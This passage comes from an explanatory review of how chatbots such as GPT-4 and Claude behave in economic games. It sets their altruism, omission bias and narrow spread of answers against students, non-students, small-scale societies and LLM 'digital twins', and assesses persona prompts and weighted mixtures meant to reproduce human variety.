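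On a set of questions split equally between the two types, the models would therefore choose the altruistic option about 75% of the time and people about 50%. Almost all of this 25-point gap comes from the questions where helping means doing nothing. The gap is about 49 points on those questions, and there is almost none when helping means acting.

A preference for inaction can't explain all of this. A model that always chose inaction would pick the altruistic option 0% of the time when it required action and 100% of the time when it didn't, for an average of 50%, the same as people. The reported figures fit a combination of altruism and a preference for inaction, each worth about 25 points. Altruism raises the models' rate on every question, while the preference for inaction raises it further when helping means doing nothing (50 + 25 + 25 = 100) and cancels the increase when helping means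 acting (50 + 25 − 25 = 50). If that is right, the models are more altruistic than this sample, but a researcher could double the gap or eliminate it by choosing different questions.

A preference for leaving existing arrangements alone doesn't explain GPT-4's choices as dictator, because a dictator has no existing arrangement to keep and has to name an amount.

### Doing nothing and saying "no"

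Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. People show this bias, but the models showed it more strongly in the 13 moral dilemmas. According to Dolan, the models favoured doing nothing whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

Cheung and colleagues then ran a second study with 474 people, using reworded dilemmas, and a third with 491 people, using everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum. In both studies, most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so a model could reverse its advice when the question was phrased the opposite way.

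An example from 404 Media shows why researchers need several versions of a question to separate these habits from altruism. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. To help, you have to leave the call. If you are instead already sitting with your roommate before the call begins, you help by staying where you are. Each situation can lead to either of two questions:

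| Situation | Question | Answer that helps the roommate | Answer that leaves things as they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the call to help? | Yes | No |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | No | Yes |
| With the roommate | Do you leave to join the call? | No | No |
| With the roommate | Do you stay with the roommate? | Yes | Yes |

Someone who always says "no" helps in two of the four cases, and someone who always prefers inaction helps in a different pair. If a researcher asked only "Do you leave to join the call?", both would give the same helpful answer as someone who cared about the roommate.

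In the Reddit dilemmas, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points depending on whether the question called for "yes" or "no". The difference for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the two biases. Both biases appeared in the chatbot version but not in the base model or in Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that the biases came from post-training, at least in Llama, but it doesn't establish where the altruism came from.

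Models also differ in how strongly they prefer inaction. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, gave eight models 218 moral dilemmas, each in two forms. In one dilemma, the model decides whether to have a friend put down a badly injured deer or, in the second form, whether to stop a friend who is about to do it. Answering "no" both times means the deer lives in one case and dies in the other. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave this pair of answers in 6.3% of the dilemmas and Gemma 3 12B in 55.0%. Gemini was more inclined to act than not, since it answered "yes" to both forms in 22.7% of the dilemmas.

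These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. The average rate was about 30% in this set and 17% in a random sample from the larger collection. Inaction always meant answering "no", so the test can't separate the two biases as the four roommate questions can. The test also had no human participants, so it doesn't show how many of the eight models would be more passive than people.

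### Students and non-students in the same games

Belot and colleagues ran their comparison when a new laboratory opened in Oxford, so none of the participants had taken part in an experiment there before. They recruited 63 students and 65 non-students, and found the non-students through university staff emails, local shops, newspapers and pubs. Participants played for real money and earned £10.70 on average.

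The dictator game produced the largest difference. Dictators had £10 to divide, and 57% of the students gave nothing, compared with 17% of the non-students. The table expresses the results as shares of the money available, next to those of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 in the MobLab games:

| Choice | Oxford students | Oxford non-students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average dictator's gift | 16% | 35% | 50% |
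| Average investment in the trust game | 35% | 82% | ≈46% |
| Return after a full investment | 28% on average | 44% on average | Most often 50% |
| First contribution to public goods | 50% | 56% | ≈52% |

GPT-4 was clearly more generous than the non-students only as dictator. As investor, it fell between the two groups, well below the non-students. After a full investment, it usually returned half of the tripled money, as did 87% of the non-students. It contributed slightly less than they did in the public goods game, although the Oxford players got back only 0.4 tokens for each token they contributed, compared with 50 cents per dollar on MobLab.

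Other differences in the rules may account for some of the gap between the trust figures of 46% and 82%. An Oxford investor had to send the whole £10 or nothing, so a cautious person who would have sent £5 could not do so. The other player had to return half of the tripled money or nothing. GPT-4 could choose any amount.

The sample was also small, with roughly 30 dictators in each group because only half of the participants played that role. Belot and colleagues say that neither group is representative of the population. But the difference in dictator giving is too large to attribute to chance, and they found no evidence that misunderstanding caused it. The students were younger and did better on a short intelligence test. Controlling for age, test scores and gender reduced the gap in the share giving nothing from 40 percentage points to 31.

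Other studies mostly agree that students are less prosocial than other people. Belot and colleagues cite one by Carpenter, Burks and Verhoogen in which workers in Kansas City gave about twice as much as Middlebury College students in the dictator game, but the students made more generous offers in the ultimatum game. Belot and colleagues also cite a study by Cappelen and colleagues in which a nationally representative sample of adults behaved more prosocially than students.

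The clearest disagreement comes from Exadaktylos and colleagues, who gave dictator, ultimatum and trust games to a representative sample of 765 residents of one city. They separated the effect of being a student from the effect of volunteering, and concluded that student volunteers are a suitable subject pool for studying social preferences. The Oxford figures are therefore better treated as one large estimate of the difference than as a correction for every student sample.

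*Did we Overestimate the Role of Social Preferences* (2010) raises the separate possibility that students who sign up for experiments behave differently from those who don't. This is probably less of a problem for MobLab, where people play as part of a class, but that doesn't make the class any more like the wider population.

Snowberg and Yariv (2018), in *Testing the Waters*, had a better chance to measure the difference between pools because they gave the same paid survey to nearly all the students at one university, a representative US sample and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They found that the students' behaviour provides bounds on behaviour in the other groups. These bounds help predict whether other people will be above or below the student average, but they are much less useful for judging chatbots. If students are at the selfish end of the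 human range, a chatbot that gives more than they do could still be anywhere in the rest of it.

### Giving across many experiments and societies

A single university or city can be unusual, so researchers also pool results. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined more than a hundred dictator experiments and found an average gift of about 28% of the money. About 36% of dictators gave nothing, 5% gave everything and 17% gave half, which is what GPT-4 did every time. Students made up a large part of this sample too, and they gave less than non-students.

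Zhang and Ortmann's later reanalysis supported most of Engel's results. The important exception was that people give significantly less when the rules also let them take money from the other player. The MobLab game doesn't give human players or chatbots that option. A model that gives $50 when it can give anywhere from $0 to $100 may therefore behave differently if it can also take money.

The widest range of results comes from Joseph Henrich and colleagues, a team of anthropologists and economists who ran the games in small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. Their first project, published in 2001, covered 15 societies. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 26% of the stake among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. GPT-4 always offered half, which is far above the Machiguenga average and slightly below the Lamalera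 average.

Their second project, published in 2010, included the dictator game. Average gifts ranged from about 26% among the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, to about 47% in a rural town in Missouri. Across the populations, people who bought more of their food in markets tended to give more. The researchers saw this as evidence that societies develop norms for treating strangers fairly as they trade with them. If generosity depends this much on local norms, there is no single human average for a chatbot to exceed, and it is harder to tell whose habits a model might have learned from its training text.

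### One gift against five averages

How generous a dictator's gift of $50 looks depends on the people it is compared with. In the table, each human average is scaled to a $100 game, rounded to the nearest dollar, and subtracted from the average gifts of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 was the least generous of the reasoning models that Li and Shirado tested.

| People | Average gift | GPT-4's $50 | GPT-3.5's $35 | DeepSeek-R1's $28 |
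|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford students | $16 | +$34 | +$19 | +$12 |
| MobLab players | $26 | +$24 | +$9 | +$2 |
| Engel's average | $28 | +$22 | +$7 | $0 |
| Oxford non-students | $35 | +$15 | $0 | −$7 |
| Rural Missouri | $47 | +$3 | −$12 | −$19 |

GPT-4's lead in generosity shrinks by more than a third when it is compared with Oxford's non-students instead of the MobLab players, and almost disappears against people from the Missouri town. Changing the comparison group also moves GPT-3.5 from more generous than people to less generous.

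Comparison with non-students affects the reasoning models most. Of the four that Li and Shirado tested, only o1, at $42, gave more than the Oxford non-students, and it kept everything about as often as they did.

The results of the behavioural Turing test would also change. GPT-4 lost a third of its draws as dictator because keeping all $100 was the most common choice on MobLab. In a group where only 17% keep everything, an even split could easily be the most common choice, and GPT-4 would then never lose.

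These differences are rough estimates. The averages come from experiments that used different sums of money in different countries and years, and some of the groups are small. Unlike the chatbots, the people were also paid.

### Playing for nothing

Economists pay participants because someone who wants to look kind, or to think well of themselves, can give away half of a hypothetical $100 at no cost. If people do this, an unpaid chatbot that is only as generous as unpaid people will look more generous than paid people.

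Dictator game experiments have had mixed results on whether people give less when the money is real. Forsythe, Horowitz, Savin and Sefton (1994), in *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments*, found that unpaid dictators gave more than paid ones. Unpaid results also differed between sessions, while paid results were stable. Payment had much less effect on offers in the ultimatum game, where proposers have to consider rejection whether or not they are paid. Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, had Mechanical Turk workers play for either no money or $1. Dictators gave an average of about 44% with no money at stake and about 33% with $1. But Ben-Ner, Kramer and Levy (2008), in *Economic and hypothetical dictator game experiments*, found that people gave very similar average amounts whether the money was real or hypothetical.

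On this evidence, people give about the same or more when the stakes are hypothetical. Comparisons between chatbots and paid dictators may therefore overstate the chatbots' generosity, and are unlikely to understate it. This applies to comparisons with the Oxford groups, the Missouri town and most of the experiments behind the 28% average. If Oxford's non-students gave 11 points more when unpaid, as people on Mechanical Turk did, they would give $46, and GPT-4's lead would shrink from $15 to $4.

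Many of MobLab's classroom games also paid nothing, which makes them a closer comparison in terms of payment. The students still gave 26% on average, far less than the unpaid Mechanical Turk workers, so a lack of payment doesn't by itself make people as generous as GPT-4. A classroom may also encourage players to compete for the highest score.

MobLab roughly matches the chatbots' stakes but relies on students. The Oxford experiment has non-students, but it pays them. The unpaid Mechanical Turk workers are a closer match on both counts, although they aren't representative of all adults. They gave 44% on average, which is $6 less than GPT-4 gave and slightly more than o1 gave.

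### How far the broader sample reaches

The gap persisted when Cheung and colleagues used a representative sample, which is the best reply to these objections. Neither the people nor the models lost anything by choosing the altruistic option, so the people could have exaggerated their altruism, but the models still gave more altruistic answers. Selfish students and real money therefore can't explain the whole gap for these models and questions.

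But the reply doesn't apply to the size of the gap in the economic games. Many people already know the approved answer when asked whether people should save water in a drought, but there is no such familiar answer to how to divide $100 with a stranger, as the range from 26% to 47% suggests. The study also had no student group, so it can't show whether the gap would have been larger with students. Nor can it show how much of the $24 lead over MobLab players would remain with a representative sample.

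The models' task was also different, because Cheung and colleagues asked them to emulate people's decisions or advise on them. A chatbot that tells someone to stay in a job they hate is recommending a sacrifice that the other person would make, which is closer to approving of altruism than to giving anything up. A model that cooperated only when it benefited could still recommend sacrifice to others.

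The four chatbots also came before most of the reasoning models. In Kundu and colleagues' one-round prisoner's dilemma, some newer models almost always defected. Comparing these models with a different group of people can't make them look more prosocial than humans, because no group could cooperate much less than they did. If non-students cooperate more than students, as they did in a study by Anderson and colleagues that Belot and colleagues cite, a broader sample would make the models look even less cooperative.

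## The 11–20 money request game

A chatbot that had learned to be fair would give away $50 of $100 every time, because an even split is the obvious choice. Fairness could therefore explain both the claim that chatbots are more generous than people and the claim that they vary less. Researchers can test the second claim separately with a game in which fairness doesn't favor any particular answer. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduced a suitable game, although it was designed to measure how many steps ahead people think.

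### Rules and reasoning levels

Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, without seeing the other's request. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. If one player asks for 19 and the other for 20, the first earns 39 and the second earns 20. The experimenter pays the bonus, so undercutting doesn't reduce the other player's earnings.

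A level-0 player doesn't think about the other player's choice and asks for 20, the largest certain amount. A level-1 player expects the other to ask for 20 and so asks for 19. A level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and so on.

If everyone asked for the same number, nobody would earn the bonus, and in most cases a player could do better by asking for one less. In the game's Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy, players choose at random among several numbers. This makes the game a useful test of how much answers vary, because even perfectly rational players would give different answers.

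Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University, who played for real money and hadn't studied game theory. The last column shows what each request would earn on average against these students, including bonuses.

| Request | Students | Equilibrium | Average earnings against the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (level 0) | 6% | 5% | 20.0 |
| 19 (level 1) | 12% | 10% | 20.2 |
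| 18 (level 2) | 30% | 15% | 20.4 |
| 17 (level 3) | 32% | 20% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 6% | 25% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 1% | 25% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 13% | 0% | 11.0 to 14.2 |

About three quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, and most of them explained their choice with this kind of step-by-step reasoning. Those who asked for 16 or less often said they had guessed. The human standard deviation of about 2 shekels therefore comes partly from differences in how far people think ahead and partly from guesswork.

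Generosity could still have a small effect on requests. Asking for 17 earns a player the most against these students. Asking for 18 instead costs the player 2.6 shekels on average but raises the other player's expected bonus from 1.2 to 6.4 shekels, because so many students ask for 17. A player who cared equally about both payoffs would therefore ask for 18, one shekel more than a selfish player would.

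### Eight chatbots, 1,000 sessions each

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) gave this game to eight chatbots in early 2024, running 1,000 separate sessions with each model at a temperature of 0.5. They report that a temperature of 1 gave about the same results. Their paper, *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

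The November 2023 version of GPT-4 requested 19 in every session. Claude 3 Opus almost always requested 19 too, and Claude 3 Sonnet almost always requested 20. GPT-4's answers also bunched in the dictator game, but this game has nothing to split, so a fairness norm isn't necessary to produce bunching. But 19 is the obvious first step for anyone who notices the bonus, so the result doesn't show that chatbots would bunch in a game where no answer stands out.

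To measure how far each model was from the students, Gao and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the shares of people and of model answers on request *k*, and *m*ₖ is the average of the two, it is

½ Σₖ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*m*ₖ) + ½ Σₖ *q*ₖ ln(*q*ₖ/*m*ₖ).

The result is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no choices in common. GPT-4 scored 0.50, and the other models ranged from 0.39 for Llama 3 8B to 0.56 for Claude 3 Sonnet. A player who picked each of the ten numbers equally often would score about 0.14, so random choice was closer to the students' choices than any of the eight models was. Saxena and colleagues' results for the models of late 2026 were similar.

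GPT-3.5 was an exception to the narrow spread, with a standard deviation of 2.6 shekels, more than the students'. It still scored 0.42 because it often asked for numbers that few people choose. Some of this variety came from mistakes. When explaining its requests for 12, 15 and 16, it wrongly described the resulting payoff as the maximum available.

Claude 3 Opus sometimes explained a request for 20 by saying that equal requests would be fair. Gao and colleagues suggest that its post-training made it favour fairness even in this game. If so, the game doesn't completely remove the effect of fairness. GPT-4, however, explained its requests for 19 by the chance of a bonus.

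Bunching also lowers earnings in this game. Two copies of GPT-4 that both ask for 19 shekels earn 19 each and never win the bonus. Two of the students, paired at random, would earn about 20.3 each on average, because their requests vary enough to give each a 16% chance of asking for exactly one shekel less than the other and winning the bonus.

### When the rules or the language change

Arad and Rubinstein also tested two variants. In the "cycle" version, a player who asks for 20 also earns the bonus if the other asks for 11. In the "costless" version, everyone who chooses a number below 20 receives 17 shekels plus any bonus, so players who think further ahead and choose 18 or less give up no more money than those who choose 19. The share of students choosing 19 rose from 12% in the original game to 47% in the cycle version and 40% in the costless version.

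GPT-4 chose 19 every time in both variants, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that it doesn't respond to the rules as people do. Arad and Rubinstein's figures show that people shifted heavily towards 19 in the costless version, and their test found the change in the mix of 17s, 18s and 19s significant. Gao and colleagues nevertheless state that people's choices didn't change significantly.

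GPT-4 gave the same answer in the original game and the cycle version. In a behavioural Turing test, that answer would win about 26% of draws in the original game but 53% in the cycle version, where 19 was the most common human choice.

Changing the language could also shift a model's answers without making them more varied. GPT-4 asked for 19 in English but almost always for 20 in Chinese. When Gao and colleagues repeated the English test in October 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet had switched from almost always asking for 20 to almost always asking for 19. Tightly clustered answers in one test therefore aren't evidence of a stable preference.

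### Attempts to make the answers more human

Gao and colleagues tried several ways of bringing the models closer to the students:

| Change | GPT-4's distance from the students | GPT-3.5's distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Told to take a deep breath | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Told that the task matters to the user's career | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Told to be a human player | 0.50 | 0.53 |
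| Examples asking for 18, 19 and 20 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Examples asking for 11, 12 and 13 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Given Arad and Rubinstein's paper to consult | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Trained further on the students' answers | 0.01 (GPT-4o) | 0.03 |

Prompt wording had no effect on GPT-4 but affected some small models. The deep-breath prompt cut the distance between Llama 3 8B's choices and human choices from 0.39 to 0.19, although random choice would still have been closer. Gao and colleagues say that such changes didn't make the small models more human-like, which is too strong in this case.

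Giving the models personas didn't help either. The researchers recruited 143 Americans to play the game, then gave the models each person's age, gender, income, religion and other details. The models' answers didn't become more varied or closer to those of the people described. Income and religion may be poor predictors of how many steps ahead a person thinks.

Showing the models example answers moved their own answers towards those numbers. Gao and colleagues describe this as copying, but some models seem to have continued the series instead. After examples of 11, 12 and 13, GPT-3.5 asked for 14 in every session. After examples of 18, 19 and 20, Claude 3 Opus averaged 17.1. Whether the models were copying or continuing the series, three different examples often produced a new cluster of answers.

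One remedy was to give GPT-4 the original paper, which contained the human results it was supposed to predict. This brought its choices about as close to those results as random choices would be.

Further training worked best. The researchers built 108 examples that matched the students' choices, with reasons reconstructed from the paper, and trained GPT-4o on them. A statistical test no longer found a significant difference between its answers and the students'. But the model had just learned that same distribution, so the result doesn't show that it would predict choices in a new game. Even after this training, the standard deviation of its answers was 1.45 shekels, and it fell to 1.00 when the researchers tested the model again in October. Centaur, the Llama version trained on psychology data, had a standard deviation of 0.20 without training on these examples.

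Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, had more success by supplying the variety themselves. Without their prompts, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 sessions. Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts, most of which described a player who thinks a certain number of steps ahead, and calculated which mixture best matched the Tel Aviv students' choices. Nearly half the weight went to a prompt for a player who varies between levels 1, 2 and 3, and another third to one for a player who varies between levels 0 and 5.

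The researchers measured distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a related measure that rises sharply when a model rarely makes choices that people do make. The mixture reduced this from 2.7 to 0.3. It also came much closer to people's choices than the unaided model did in the costless and cycle versions, although the researchers had fitted it only to the original game.

A harder test used 1,500 games drawn at random from 883,320 new ones, with 4,500 human players. In the average game, the mixture assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the unaided model did. GPT-4o could therefore produce human-like variety in games it had almost certainly never seen, but only when the researchers told it to reason differently in different sessions.

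### One fixed level or many

A chatbot that asks for 19 every time might be unable to think more than one step ahead, or it might be able to but not do it. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, compared three standard models with three reasoning models, collecting 100 answers from each. In the 11–20 game, only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reasoned at least as many steps ahead as the students, while o1 mostly reasoned fewer steps ahead than they did.

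The order changed in the "beauty contest", a game in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 chooses 33, one who expects 33 chooses 22, and repeating this reasoning endlessly leads to 0. In this game, o1 went several steps further than people typically do, so its poor showing in the 11–20 game doesn't reflect a general limit of one step.

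The beauty contest is much better known, which may explain some of the difference. When Gao and colleagues asked their models to state the rules, the models described the beauty contest correctly 75% to 100% of the time and the 11–20 game almost never. This makes a memorised answer to the 11–20 game less likely, though the game may still have been in their training text.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) argues that a model plays at one fixed level, which depends on its size and the type of game. Teo tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the beauty contest, each model mostly chose one or two numbers, and raising the temperature only widened the cluster. Combining models with different settings raised a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200.

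The levels are less certain, because the same guess can imply a different number of steps depending on where the reasoning began. The largest model always guessed 44.4, which doesn't fit the sequence of 50, 33 and 22 but is two thirds of two thirds of 100. The model may therefore have started from the highest possible number instead of the middle.

Newer models can vary their level of reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, changed the request range to 50–70 and paid the largest bonus for asking for two less than the opponent, so the sequence became 70, 68, 66 and so on. They told each model how many steps its opponent would think, and the correct answer ranged from one to ten steps deep. Qwen 3.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 answered correctly in 89% to 91% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in 49%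 and was within one step in 99%, usually stopping one step short against opponents that thought more steps ahead.

A model could get these answers by subtracting two repeatedly, so Zhang and Sarkar added a five-player version whose correct answers run 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on. Qwen and DeepSeek still got about 86% right, Gemma 71% and Sonnet 41%. These models can reason much further than the three steps at which Arad and Rubinstein's students stopped. However, the models were told about their opponent, so the test doesn't show what they would ask for without that information.

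Models can also work out an opponent's habits for themselves. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 computer opponents with exploitable patterns. The strongest models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, won more often than 411 people who had faced the same opponents. The researchers also fitted simple programs to the players' moves, and the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked the opponent in more detail than the one for people.

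Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that chatbots recall textbook solutions to well-known games from their training text, while people work out approximate solutions with limited time and memory. This doesn't explain GPT-4's behaviour in the 11–20 game, where the textbook solution is to choose at random, asking for 15 or 16 half the time and for 19 only a tenth of the time.

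## Models told to be particular people

In the money request game, GPT-4o gave varied answers once Manning and Horton told it to think differently in different sessions. The players described in their prompts were invented. If a model instead received data about real people and answered as each of them, the differences between those people might restore the missing variety without anyone needing to design it. Researchers call a model used this way a digital twin.

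So far, digital twins' answers have mostly varied less than people's. Models given invented profiles can match human choices much more closely, but only if researchers use those choices to set how often each profile appears.

### Twins built from 500 answers

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science Advances*, reports an unusually large test of digital twins. The test used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans each spent almost two and a half hours answering about 500 questions. These included 279 questions on personality, 85 on cognitive abilities, 34 on economic preferences and 14 on demographics such as age, income and political party. For each person, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the full set of answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and told it to answer new questions as that person would.

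The researchers then invited the same people to join 19 new studies on subjects such as online privacy, news sharing and hiring algorithms. The studies measured 164 outcomes, and 1,784 people took part. Each participant's twin answered the same questions.

Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' for each outcome, and the average was 0.197. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins captured the differences between people perfectly, and 0 that they captured none. The researchers also measured accuracy, which is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the answer scale.

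| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| The 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The other 486 answers helped the model tell people apart but hardly improved its accuracy. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model that predicts 3 for both and a model that predicts 3 and 5 are each off by one point per person, but only the second correctly identifies who would give the higher answer.

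The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant for 140. In the privacy study, about 600 people each rated how much their privacy would be violated by either no advertising, untargeted advertising, or advertising based only on the page they were visiting. The three groups' average ratings ranged from 1.7 to 2.7, but all of their twins answered 1, "not at all".

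The personal data moved the model's answers only part of the way from its usual ones toward those of the people it represented. On average, the twins' answers differed by 17.5% of the scale from those of the model with no personal data, and by 25.2% from those of the people they represented. They were closest to the answers of the model that had only demographic data, differing by 13.2%. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes this as answering like an average woman instead of an individual one.

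Changing the model or its settings didn't raise the correlation much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several other models, but the highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.

Part of the problem is that the 500 answers don't contain enough information. Peng and colleagues gave the same data to a conventional machine-learning program and trained it separately on each outcome, using up to 650 people's actual answers. Its correlation still stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen no answers to the new questions, did about as well on this measure as the program did when trained on 180 people's answers.

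When information is this limited, good guesses vary less than people's actual choices. Suppose half of a group of dictators will give $0 and half will give $50, and nothing in the data shows who will do which. Guessing $25 for everyone gives the smallest average squared error, but the guesses don't vary. Narrow answers are therefore reasonable as guesses about individuals, but they simulate a population poorly.

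An earlier study by Park and colleagues, who built twins from two-hour interviews, reported a much higher correlation. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated it across questions for each person, rather than across people for each question. A twin can do well on that measure by giving high answers where most people do, even if its answers don't reflect how the person it models differs from others.

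### Trust, fairness and taxes

None of the 19 studies used a money game like those on MobLab. The closest was a survey about redistribution, answered by 1,163 people and each person's twin. In the table, a higher number means stronger agreement.

| Statement | Scale | People: mean (SD) | Twins: mean (SD) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people can be trusted | 1–3 | 1.73 (0.73) | 2.22 (0.93) | 0.30 |
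| Most people try to be fair | 1–3 | 2.04 (0.74) | 2.29 (0.89) | 0.30 |
| I would pay higher taxes to improve everyone's health care | 1–5 | 3.27 (1.36) | 3.61 (1.53) | 0.61 |
| The government should raise the living standards of the poor | 1–5 | 3.55 (1.28) | 3.44 (1.65) | 0.62 |

The twins were more trusting than people and more willing to pay for others' health care, but slightly less supportive of government help for the poor. Their answers to all four questions varied more than people's, which is unusual.

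The twins' answers to the trust question were more spread out than people's because the twins mostly picked one extreme or the other, so the wider spread doesn't mean that they reproduced human variety. The question had only three answers, so the share choosing each can be calculated from the means and standard deviations. About 9% of twins gave the middle answer, "depends", compared with 39% of people. About 57% of twins said that most people can be trusted, compared with 17% of people.

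These results are only weak evidence about generosity, because the trust question is about how other people behave, and agreeing to a hypothetical tax costs nothing. Peng and colleagues also found signs that twins lean towards socially desirable answers, which could make them look more generous in a survey.

### Turning trait levels into a prompt

Jackson and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with 119,147 choices that 78,657 people had made on MobLab and then looking for prompts that would lead GPT-4.1 to make similar ones. The choices covered ten roles. Seven were from the games that Mei and colleagues used, and the other three were from the beauty contest, a game in which two oil companies choose how much to produce, and a game in which five players share a fishing ground.

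Each prompt had a trait profile in place of the usual "helpful assistant" instruction, followed by the game instructions. For example, one profile began "You are a player characterized by the following profile", defined 1 as the lowest level and 5 as the highest, and listed "Altruism: 2 out of 5" and "Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5". The researchers collected ten answers for every combination of profile and role.

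The profiles use five traits: altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. Each trait has five levels, so there are 5 possible profiles with one trait, 125 (5³) with three, and 3,125 with all five.

Changing a single trait usually had the effect the trait's name suggests. Raising altruism made the model give more as dictator, return more as banker and contribute more to public goods, but hardly changed how many boxes it opened in the bomb risk game. Raising strategic sophistication lowered its guesses in the beauty contest.

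Xie, Mei and colleagues had already shown in *Using large language models to categorize strategic situations* (2025) that varying the prompt could produce the full range of human choices in several classic games. Their prompts were short character sketches instead of numbers. In the dictator game, for example, Mei, Xie and colleagues report in *AI Behavioral Science* that a sketch of a "naturally generous" person leads the model to give 70% of the money, while a sketch of an assertive person who puts their own benefit first leads it to give 30%.

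### Weighting the profiles

No single profile reproduces the human spread, so Jackson and colleagues mixed them. If *F*ⱼ is the distribution of the model's choices under profile *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the share of players who get that profile, the mixture is

*w*₁*F*₁ + *w*₂*F*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*F*ₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. For each role, the researchers chose the weights that gave the smallest Wasserstein distance between the mixture and people's choices.

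In the earlier example, 30% of people give $0 as dictator, 20% give $25 and 50% give $50. If one profile always gives $0, another $25 and a third $50, weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 match people exactly. Without the $25 profile, the best possible mixture is $5 away from the human distribution. A close match therefore needs profiles that together cover the choices people make, and weights that put those choices in the right proportions.

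Jackson and colleagues tried every combination of the five traits to find out how many this takes. Risk aversion was the best single trait across the ten roles, and it greatly reduced the distance from people's choices in every role. The best pair added strategic sophistication, and the best three added trust. With those three, the mixtures largely overlapped with people's choices in most games. A fourth and fifth trait made little further difference except for the ultimatum proposer.

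Three traits sufficed because their 125 profiles covered most of the range of human choices in each role, and weighting the profiles brought the overall distribution close to the human one. Altruism, the most obvious trait for a study of generosity, wasn't among the best three because it has little effect in the bomb risk game, the beauty contest or the production game, and so can't add the variety missing there. When the researchers chose traits for each role separately, fairness was the best single trait for the dictator and the ultimatum responder, and two traits were often enough to match the human distribution as closely as a random sample of 1,000 people would.

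The beauty contest was the hardest to match, but using all five traits together still cut the distance by 84% compared with the model's default choices.

### Predicting a game left out of the fit

The weights differ by role, so the mixtures don't describe a single population playing all ten roles. A stricter test is whether one profile can describe one person across several games. Jackson and colleagues tried this with the 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, matching each person to the profile whose choices were closest to theirs.

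With one trait, the median person's profile was off by 13% of the answer range, compared with 29% for the default prompt. But for 448 people, about a quarter of the group, no profile came within 10%. Having many profiles to choose from also makes some close matches likely by chance.

The researchers therefore left out one game at a time, chose each person's profile using only the other games, and used it to predict that person's choice in the omitted game. For comparison, they trained a machine-learning program on other people's choices in that game. The program's average error was about 19% of the answer range, and the table gives the other errors relative to it.

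| Prediction | Error relative to the program | Approximate share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles, with the best number of traits for each game | 1.11 | 21% |
| Profiles with strategic sophistication only | 1.24 | 24% |
| Profiles with altruism, trust and fairness | 1.26 | 24% |
| Profiles with all five traits | 1.35 | 26% |
| A randomly chosen person's choice | 1.43 | 27% |
| A random number | 1.73 | 33% |

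The profiles carried some information from one game to another. The figure of 1.11 is too favorable, though, because the researchers picked the number of traits for each game after seeing which number predicted best. With the same traits for every game, the error was at least 1.24 times the program's.

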